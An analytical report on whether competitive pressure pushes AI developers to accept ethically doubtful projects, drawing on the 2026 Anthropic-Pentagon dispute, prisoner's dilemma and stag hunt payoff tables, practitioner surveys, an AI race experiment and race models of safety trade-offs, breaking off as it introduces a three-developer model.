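# How competitive pressure shapes AI developers' decisions to accept ethically doubtful projects

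## What does competition have to do with accepting a doubtful project?

Companies that build AI systems sometimes must decide whether to accept work that their own employees think is wrong, such as software for weapons, surveillance tools, or a contract that lets the customer use a model however it likes. Firms that accept often argue that a rival would have taken the work anyway. Game theory and a small record of actual cases can help answer whether competition really pushes firms into such work or mostly gives them a justification afterwards.

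One of those cases unfolded over two days in February 2026. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) wanted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to agree to "all lawful uses". That term lets the customer do anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive refused to drop them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon agreement, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with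 the Pentagon*. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* described this more bluntly, writing that OpenAI "signed the deal that Anthropic wouldn't." Goldman also wrote that the limits OpenAI described were essentially the ones Anthropic had asked for.

### What makes a project doubtful

In this report, a project is doubtful when there are ethical reasons to refuse it, either raised by people inside the firm or found in the firm's published principles. The project can be a product, a customer, a contract or one term in a contract. At Anthropic, it was a single contract term. Amodei did not object to the customer. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations and that partially autonomous weapons are vital to defending democracies.

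Under this definition, whether a project is doubtful depends only on the firm's principles and the views of its own people. A contract can therefore be doubtful at one company and routine at another, whether or not it is actually wrong. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports a survey of commercial AI firms in which nearly 65% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using AI for lethal purposes, and 11% were not. Respondents weren't asked about a particular weapon or contract, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. If the split is roughly right, a firm that refuses lethal work on principle has many competitors that don't share that principle.

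Accepting a doubtful project is also a different decision from cutting safety tests on an ordinary one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, counts both among the costs of responsible development but treats them separately. Testing takes time and money, and a safer product may perform worse, like a self-driving car with a speed limit. Refusing to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it may undermine civil liberties means giving up the revenue from that system. A firm could test its products thoroughly and still sell them to a secret police force, or turn down all military work and still rush out its chatbot.

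Much of the evidence on competition is about speed. For example, the case studies in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) found that competition increased pressure on organisations to deploy quickly, and suggest that this can weaken ethical oversight even in firms publicly committed to responsible AI. That is a reason to expect firms to give objections less consideration, but it doesn't show which customers they will accept.

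Customer pressure also works differently for doubtful projects than for unsafe products. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it, which gives a company a selfish reason to be careful. With a doubtful project, the buyer is often the one who wants the objectionable use, and the people harmed, such as those under surveillance, aren't customers.

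### Three ways a rival can matter

Refusing a doubtful project costs a developer money. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A monopolist that turned down such work would also lose the fee, but under competition the fee may go to a rival that is trying to overtake the firm that refused and can spend the money on chips and researchers. The loss needn't be crippling. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

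According to the replacement argument, a rival may do the work if a developer refuses it, so refusing may change only who does it. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Amodei had offered to help the military move smoothly to another provider.

The influence argument is that insiders can steer a technology and outsiders can't. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that the Pentagon plans a working group of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), cloud providers and its own officials, and that OpenAI will take part. It also says it asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab. A firm that turns down such a customer gives up at least some of that access, and a less scrupulous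 competitor may gain it.

How much each of these considerations matters depends on whether the firm is ahead of or behind its competitors, rich or short of money, and easy or hard to replace.

A market leader is hard to replace, at least for a while. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, and that a senior official conceded replacing it would be massively disruptive. "Someone else will do it" was then a weak argument for Anthropic to accept a doubtful project, but it got stronger with each competitor the Pentagon cleared.

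When a leading firm refuses a project, a firm that is behind has a chance to take it. Axios' source named xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the lab that had already told the Pentagon it would accept all lawful use at any classification level. xAI may have agreed because it was behind, but it may also have agreed out of conviction, since Musk had long mocked his rivals' approach to safety as "woke".

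A start-up with a few months of cash left has the most to lose from turning down a paid project, and the least reason to think that its refusal will stop anything. It has little influence over the technology whether it accepts or refuses.

Contractors often don't choose their projects. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, surveyed practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had dropped or, in the practitioners' view, should have dropped. One described a tool for pulling lease details out of documents. The practitioner had warned that the model would make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the work went ahead. That warning was about reliability rather than ethics, but a contractor with a moral objection faces the same choice between building the tool and risking losing the client to someone who will.

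### Two firms and one contract

Suppose two firms, A and B, can each accept or refuse the same doubtful contract. The contract is worth 10, which they split if both accept. Each firm that accepts loses 4 in conscience and reputation. If the project goes ahead, both firms count a loss of 3, whoever does the work, because both think the project makes the world worse.

If both refuse, each gets 0. If both accept, each gets 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. If only one accepts, it gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, and the firm that refused gets −3. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

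| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **A accepts** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B refuses, A gets 3 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets −2 by accepting and −3 by refusing. So A does better by accepting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both accept and get −2, when both could have had 0 by refusing.

That is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect alone, the reward for cooperating together, the punishment for defecting together, and the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Here they are 3, 0, −2, and −3.

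These numbers illustrate the replacement argument. Once B has accepted, A suffers the loss of 3 whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect A's decision. A only has to weigh a fee of 5 against a cost of 4.

Now add a penalty of 5 for accepting alone. One place it could come from is staff and customers who walk out in disgust, which is much easier when there is a rival with clean hands to walk to. The lone acceptor now gets 3 − 5 = −2:

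| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, −2 |
| **A accepts** | −2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B refuses, A now does better to refuse as well (0 against −2). If B accepts, A still does better to accept (−2 against −3). Both refusing and both accepting are stable outcomes, because in each case neither firm gains by switching on its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) retells a story from Rousseau in which hunters can bring down a deer only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Hunting deer is better for everyone, but anyone who doubts the others will go after a hare.

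Askell and colleagues give the general rule of comparing the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates. Refusing gives A an expected −3 × (1 − *p*), and accepting gives −2 whatever B does, so A should refuse if it thinks the chance that B will refuse is greater than one in three. With a penalty of 4, the threshold rises to one in two. With a penalty below 3, A should accept however confident it is that B will refuse, and the firms are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

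### Why it matters which game it is

If A knows for certain that B will refuse, A refuses too in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge makes accepting more attractive, because A gains 3 by accepting rather than refusing when B refuses, but only 1 when B accepts. Promises between the firms are worth very little in the prisoner's dilemma, since each does best by breaking its word while the other keeps it. Some form of enforcement has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game the payoffs are already good enough, and the firms mainly lack trust.

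Staff at Google and OpenAI seem to have thought their employers were in an assurance game. While Anthropic was holding out, more than 200 of them signed an open letter asking their leaders to stand with it. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). That is right if each company would refuse once it was sure the others would. But OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood, because Amodei had published his refusal the day before, and it signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway. I'm cautious about treating this as proof of a prisoner's dilemma, because OpenAI maintains that its contract protects the same limits, so by its own account it never accepted what Anthropic had refused.

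Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because a firm that accepts a project today may lose its rival's restraint later. Skyrms works through an example where this happens when there is a 60% chance of another round. In the first table above, if each firm refuses until the other accepts once, and always accepts after that, the game changes when the chance of another such contract passes 60%. The firms still need to trust each other. As Skyrms says, repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the one the deer hunters face, but doesn't solve it. Askell and colleagues do consider the stag hunt easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma.

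### What the example leaves out

The customer in these tables can only pay, but a real customer can also punish firms that refuse. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon stripped it of its military contracts, designated it a "supply chain risk" and told all defence contractors to stop using its model. The second table can include such punishment if the customer takes some amount from every firm that refuses. Once that amount passes 2, both firms refusing is worse for them than both accepting, so the good outcome disappears however much they trust each other. The Pentagon may have partly intended to influence other firms. One official told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. Seventeen former national security officials warned in court that October that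 the designation could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Staff can also punish a company for accepting a project, but it's hard to say how much. By March nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had signed the open letter, but Fortune (2026) named only one person who had left OpenAI over the controversy, its hardware and robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski. Signing a letter harms a company much less than quitting does. If the penalty for being the only company to accept is 1 or 2 rather than 5, it doesn't change the game.

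The 4 subtracted for conscience is the hardest number to verify, because only the firm knows it. If it were 1 and the rest of the first table stayed the same, each firm would get 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 when both accept, which is better than the 0 from both refusing. There would be no dilemma, because each firm would simply want the contract. An outsider would still see both firms accept and each express regret that the other left it no choice.

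The claim "we had no choice" is convenient, but it's false in all of these games. Even in the prisoner's dilemma a firm can refuse, though doing so lowers its payoff by 1 if its rival accepts. Public explanations are a poor guide to motive, and sometimes they leave out ethical concerns. Chappidi and Singh mention Alpaca, a language model that Stanford withdrew after criticism over misinformation, but the university's spokesperson talked only about the cost of keeping it running. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers for the sake of analysis, but they don't find this plausible and warn that treating companies that way "can be self-fulfilling". In the assurance game, for example, a manager who is sure that every rival will accept has a good reason to accept first.

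## Do firms under more competitive pressure accept more?

Some firms probably do accept more doubtful projects under competitive pressure, but there is little evidence from AI firms, and the best of it concerns shortage of money rather than rivals. A direct test would offer the same doubtful project to similar firms that face different numbers of competitors and count the acceptances, but nobody seems to have run one. The evidence comes from a few surveys and interview studies of people who build or sell AI, a laboratory game about an AI race, and a larger body of work on competition and misconduct in other industries.

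### Projects that organisations dropped

Chappidi and Singh, whose survey supplied the lease-reading tool example in the previous section, gathered cases from a public, crowdsourced repository of AI incidents and from their own online survey. They searched the repository's 2,109 entries for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", excluded systems that had only been changed or had been reinstated, and kept 91. The survey's 28 usable respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been dropped.

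Ethical concerns figured in 81 of the 91 public cases but in only 3 of the 17 survey cases. Chappidi and Singh expected a gap, because the repository exists to record harm. Journalists and campaigners write about systems that are already in use, and in 85% of the public cases organisations dropped the system only after deployment. Outsiders can see that a system discriminates but usually can't see its budget, and projects dropped during planning rarely make the news. This helps explain why shortages of money, skills or computing power appear in 4 of the 91 public cases but in 9 of the 17 survey cases.

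The survey gives better evidence of what happens inside firms, but it is tiny, and its respondents were recruited through professional networks and open calls. Even if the 17 cases were a random sample, 3 out of 17 would be consistent with a true share from about 4% to 43%.

Five systems in the survey went ahead despite reasons to stop them, but the reasons respondents gave were technical problems, lack of resources and similar faults rather than ethical doubts. The three systems that raised ethical concerns were a chatbot for public assistance applications, a tool for spotting high-risk labour operations and an assistant for software engineers. The organisations abandoned all three, so the survey contains no example of a firm knowingly accepting an ethically doubtful project, under competitive pressure or otherwise.

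The survey also wasn't designed to find a link between competitive pressure and accepting projects. Respondents ticked reasons from a list of six categories, none of which covers what competitors were doing. The closest example is an organisation that tried to build its own language model "to compete" with industry. It was behind, short of data and computing power, and gave up at the evaluation stage after finding that buying a model was cheaper or easier.

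### Selling to the Pentagon

The earlier figures on lethal use come from a survey in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis that Andrew Bowne, a US military officer, finished in February 2023. He invited 370 firms to take part and got complete answers from 111: 49 early-stage start-ups, 51 firms with later funding and 11 public companies. He also interviewed 15 executives and senior managers.

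Nobody disagreed that ethics in AI matters to their company, so the question was not very informative. Respondents' complaints were about procurement. 88% agreed at least somewhat that competing for a Pentagon contract is slower and harder than competing for a commercial one, and 79% that performing it costs more. Only 9% expected the work to hurt their image. In the interviews, nearly everyone discussed ethics, but nobody called it an absolute deal-breaker. Bowne concludes that ethics matters less than the cost and difficulty of contracting.

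Bowne's sample probably understates how much ethics matters to firms. He got far more replies from LinkedIn messages, where recipients could look up his background, than from emails, and companies that want nothing to do with the military had little reason to answer a military officer's questionnaire. A quarter of the firms already earned 70% or more of their revenue from the Pentagon. The survey also came at least three years before the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, and a firm can be comfortable with military customers but still object to a particular clause.

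One interviewee from a large firm would sell general-purpose tools, which they compared to cars, but probably not purpose-built weapons, which they compared to tanks. Several from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable with lethal use even with a human in control. Most of the 15 interviewees would have been comfortable with lethal use under human control, including some from start-ups and some from large technology companies.

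In the interviews, smaller, newer firms described recurring revenue as vital to staying afloat, while larger ones could afford to gamble on a big contract. A Pentagon contract also impresses other customers. One chief executive was willing to accept very low margins because the credential could bring in ten times as much from commercial customers. An unknown firm competing against famous ones would therefore lose much more than the fee by refusing the contract.

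Yet the same need for cash made start-ups wary of some military work. They distrusted small contracts that came with a promise of bigger ones later, and one chief executive said of companies living on occasional small grants that the Pentagon had "killed them". Commercial competition could also give firms a selfish reason to refuse military work. One interviewee expected that any lethal use of a firm's AI, even indirect, would close the civilian market to that firm.

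### Start-ups and their investors

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American companies outside defence. Many disliked the term "AI" as vague marketing but used it anyway because investors and clients, whose money the companies depended on, responded to it.

One interviewee explained that clients wanted an accuracy of at least 90%. If the model fell short, the company could count an answer as correct when it appeared among the model's first five guesses instead of its first three. Clients saw a figure of at least 90% and didn't ask what it measured. Another interviewee had tested a model on deliberately varied data, which is more honest, and the model then looked worse in direct comparisons with those of companies that had used uniform data.

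That last case is the clearest report of pressure from rivals in these interviews, but it concerns how a firm presents its product, not which projects it accepts.

One interviewee said their company had turned down work it was not comfortable doing. The same company had used crowdfunding, which brings in many small investors with little control, and was looking for backers who were "not afraid to lose certain revenue". Winecoff and Watkins argue that start-ups can resist investors when they have another way to survive. That is plausible, but the causation may also run the other way, since founders with strong principles are more likely to avoid investors who would override them.

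Bessen and colleagues surveyed start-ups less than ten years old, and *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) quotes the main results. Of these start-ups, 58% had a set of AI principles. Those that shared data with high-technology firms, or had dealt with privacy regulation before, were more likely to take costly steps to honour their principles, such as dropping training data or turning down business. Perhaps a large partner gives a small firm the security to refuse work, but it could equally be that the partner insists on standards or that careful start-ups attract such partners.

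A single employee can sometimes stop a doubtful project. An interviewee given the name Erik in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) worked for a company that a government had asked to automate a university's scholarship decisions. He blocked the idea and tried to talk the government out of it. It is unclear whether a company with two months of cash left would have listened to him. Another interviewee denied that there was any trade-off between ethics and profit, arguing that customers won't pay for a model they can't trust. That argument gives a firm a commercial reason to avoid building a model that discriminates against the customer's own clients, but not to turn down a police force that wants better surveillance.

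### Inside large companies

Ethics staff also lose arguments at large technology companies, which aren't short of cash. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of them in or close to ethics work, mostly at firms with thousands of employees. Product launches took priority over ethics work. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to back the ethics team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and teams were accountable for revenue or user numbers.

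An intern at a company that depended on user engagement was assigned to show that its platform caused harm. The company would slow anything down only if his team proved that doing nothing would lose it more money, and he never saw anyone manage this. Another interviewee started his company's AI ethics programme but left because he would have had to tell teams to cancel products just before launch, with no protection if they resented it. Several interviewees mentioned features for which the right fix was not to use AI at all. Their reviews often came after a team had trained the model, when cancelling was most expensive.

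The interviewees were well placed to see objections fail, but less well placed to see objections that managers accepted before ethics staff heard of them. Many of the more than 150 people whom Ali and colleagues contacted declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements. More importantly, the pressure the interviewees describe comes mostly from deadlines, metrics and investors, which a monopolist has too. Investors may be impatient because of rivals, but an interview with someone three levels below the chief executive can't establish that.

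In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Victor Frimpong proposes that competitive pressure creates urgency, which leaves ethics reviewers with less time and less power to stop anything. He calls the result "ethics suppression", meaning that ethical review exists on paper but has little effect on decisions. He compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and finds this pattern in all four.

This is a conceptual paper, and its evidence illustrates the chain but can't test it. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and press reports, without interviews or internal records. He chose companies that were under heavy competitive pressure and had already had public controversies over ethics or governance. That selection nearly guarantees finding pressure and controversy together, and the paper has no company under light pressure for comparison. Frimpong found conflict "less visible" at Microsoft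 but still treats the company as showing that mature oversight remains at risk, even though a company in which ethical review worked well would look much the same from outside.

None of these studies asked developers whether they had taken work they disliked because of their firm's market position. No interview study seems to have asked this, which is odd given how often executives offer that explanation.

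### A race played for two pounds

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on AI competition is a game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and told each to act for a company racing towards "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount, shown here for the player choosing the row:

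| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which lost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

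Players had a strong incentive to make an unsafe move. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe earn 59 units each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the split prize. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 units if there is no setback. The chance of a setback is one in fifteen with the 60% ceiling, so the expected earnings are about 103 units. With the 90% ceiling they are about 99, still far more than 59.

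Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. They expected more safe play under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, but players chose unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They then added the group with the 10% ceiling, where players chose unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly higher in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that control for other variables.

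Those regressions are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose them after seeing the registered tests fail. They cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs and estimate how the odds of an unsafe move varied with what had just happened. Positive numbers mean more unsafe play:

| Version of the regression | Rival's last move was unsafe | Each step of lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
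| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Simple, plus player's first move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions, plus first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. They imply that a player who is equally likely to choose safe or unsafe after a safe move by the rival would choose unsafe 65% to 70% of the time after an unsafe one. The effect is positive in all four versions, but it shrinks to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a further model that gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect certain pairs being more aggressive throughout.

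The evidence for the result in the paper's title is much weaker. Only the last version of the regression links falling behind to unsafe play at the 5% level, and only barely. The two simple versions have the opposite sign. In the last version, the coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had just played safe. For players whose own last move was unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 (p = 0.011), which makes the total positive, so the further ahead these players were, the more often they chose unsafe again. This case is common, since more than half of all moves were unsafe. The data suggest that players respond to a rival's unsafe move, but don't establish that players who are behind take more risks.

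It is unclear how far the experiment's results apply to firms. Every participant had a rival, and Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so the game shows how people behave when they compete, not whether competition makes them less careful. They also warn that the link between one move and the next isn't necessarily causal. The participants were individuals who had two minutes per move and played for a £2 fee and a bonus of at most £5, whereas a company has lawyers, a board and staff who may resign.

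The bigger difference is that an unsafe move risked only the player's own winnings, so no participant had an ethical reason to refuse it, whereas a doubtful project puts the harm on other people. The copying result still matters because it fits the assurance game described earlier, in which each firm holds back only while it expects the other to. But it is evidence about matching a rival's risks, and a firm might do that and still refuse to build a weapon.

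### Competition and misconduct elsewhere

Other researchers have varied competition itself and measured its effect on plainly moral choices. The largest such study is *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023). Earlier experiments had given conflicting results, and the team suspected that the results depended on how each experiment was designed. So they invited other research groups to design tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random, and assigned 18,123 participants among them.

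Across the pooled experiments, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. A person drawn at random from the competitive condition would be less moral than a person drawn at random from the comparison condition about 52 times in 100. Results also varied a good deal between designs, by more than chance would explain. A single experiment, such as the AI race, is therefore an unreliable guide even to the direction of the effect in a slightly different setting.

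Competition can have a large effect where incentives are strong, even if its average effect is small. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in the United States. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, which the researchers interpreted as illegal leniency. These facilities were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers of polluting cars want to pass and can try another garage, while the people who breathe the fumes aren't part of the transaction.

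A developer whose customer wants a surveillance tool with no restrictions is in a similar position. But a lenient garage breaks the law, while a doubtful project can be legal, which removes one deterrent. Garages are also nearly interchangeable, so a customer can switch in minutes, whereas the Pentagon needed longer to replace the only AI model cleared for classified systems.

Competition can also reward restraint. *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) examines American manufacturers after large cuts in import tariffs between 1992 and 2005. It compares industries that the cuts exposed to new foreign competition with industries they didn't affect. Companies facing the new competition increased their social responsibility efforts, which Flammer explains as an attempt to stand out from foreign rivals.

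Differences in what customers wanted could explain the apparent conflict between the two field studies. Drivers wanted leniency, so more competition produced more of it. If some of the manufacturers' customers preferred a responsible supplier, competition gave firms a reason to become one. The effect on an AI firm would then depend on what the customers it is competing for want. A company selling mainly to the public may gain by refusing a notorious contract, but one selling mainly to the security services almost certainly won't. Bowne's interviewee who worried about losing the civilian market was making this calculation.

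However, Flammer's result may not apply to decisions about which projects to accept. Social responsibility covers a wide range of activities, many of them cheap and visible. A firm could increase its charitable giving and cut its emissions while accepting every doubtful project it was offered.

### Leaders, laggards and firms short of money

The claim with the most evidence from AI firms themselves is that a shortage of money makes it harder to refuse projects. The smaller firms in Bowne's study needed steady revenue to survive, and the start-ups in Winecoff and Watkins's study had more room to resist investors when they had other sources of funds. Both findings rest on a couple of dozen interviews or fewer, and neither study counted how often poor and rich firms accepted the same doubtful project. The findings support the claim that a poor firm has more to lose by refusing, but it may still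 refuse as often as a rich one, particularly if the work on offer is slow to pay.

The evidence on AI companies that are behind consists of individual cases, such as xAI's early agreement to all lawful uses, which may have had little to do with being behind. The race game adds one fragile coefficient. The emissions study is more suggestive, because Bennett and colleagues also found that garages used leniency to enter new markets. A newcomer has no established customers to offend and needs to give buyers a reason to switch. An AI firm trying to win its first government customers is in a similar position, and offering fewer restrictions costs less than building a better model.

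It is hardest to draw conclusions about leading firms. A firm that is ahead can more easily turn work away, but Ali and colleagues found that launch dates took priority over ethics staff's concerns at some of the largest companies in the industry, and none of these studies compares leaders with the firms chasing them. The Pentagon dispute doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic, the incumbent on classified systems, refused, while OpenAI, which was well known and had plenty of customers, signed an agreement.

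## What do models of a technology race predict?

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models in which firms race to develop a powerful but dangerous technology. Firms in these models usually take more risk than they would if they decided together. How much more depends partly on how close their rivals are, and studies of real firms offer little evidence about this effect. The models cover speed and safety, not the choice of customers, so their predictions may not apply to decisions about ethically doubtful projects.

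### How careful a leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

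In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. They call *e* "enmity", meaning how much a team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stays behind as long as

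(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake. If Δ is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, suppose the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and *e* is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team could win with just under 0.3, and it would do so because staying behind would be worth only 0.25.

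The second team never wins in this example, but its closeness makes the leader less careful. Enmity matters as much as the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to teams that promise to give away part of the prize. If the teams in the example pledged half the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, the effective enmity would halve to 0.25 and the leader's safety level would double to 0.8.

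More teams usually mean more risk, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The effect of information is more surprising. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, where a higher μ means that capability counts for more relative to cutting precautions:

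| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race risks spoiling a win it might have had anyway if it cuts precautions. With two teams, each would win half the time without cutting them, which in this model is enough for both to take full precautions, but with five teams each would win only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose.

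In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but more knowledge doesn't always add danger. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

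### Safe and unsafe moves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which firms develop either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but a firm that never takes precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The first firm to finish wins a large prize, and firms that tie split it. In the model, firms tend to copy others that are doing better rather than work out the best strategy.

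If the prize is much larger than anything firms earn along the way, the smaller payments hardly matter. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, write out the payoffs per round, so a firm that finishes sooner earns more per round. The table shows them for *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 60%, as multiples of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe firm needs:

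| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An unsafe firm always beats a safe one but has a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Two unsafe firms tie and get an expected 0.3 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, two safe firms get 1/2 each and two unsafe firms get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. Both firms do better if both are safe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% in this example. But safe firms spread through imitation only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, the point above which a firm does better by being safe when its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development takes over even though it leaves everyone worse off.

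In part of that range, the race is an assurance game. Once *p* passes 67%, a firm that is sure its rival will be safe prefers to be safe too. At 70%, its payoff is 0.5 if it is safe and 0.45 if it is unsafe. Unsafe development still spreads, because a safe firm gets nothing against an unsafe rival, and a firm that is unsure of its rival won't risk being safe.

When the risk is below 33%, both firms do better by being unsafe because they reach the prize sooner. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating every race in the same way. In very long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, firms can be more cautious than is best for them collectively. Cimpeanu and colleagues find less unsafe development in simulations where a few firms compete with many others and most compete with only a few, a pattern that is probably closer to the real AI industry.

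These thresholds may not describe people well. In the race played for £2, participants chose unsafe moves equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although the model predicts mostly unsafe play at 60% and mostly safe play at 90%.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three frontier developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between customers and research into more capable models. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

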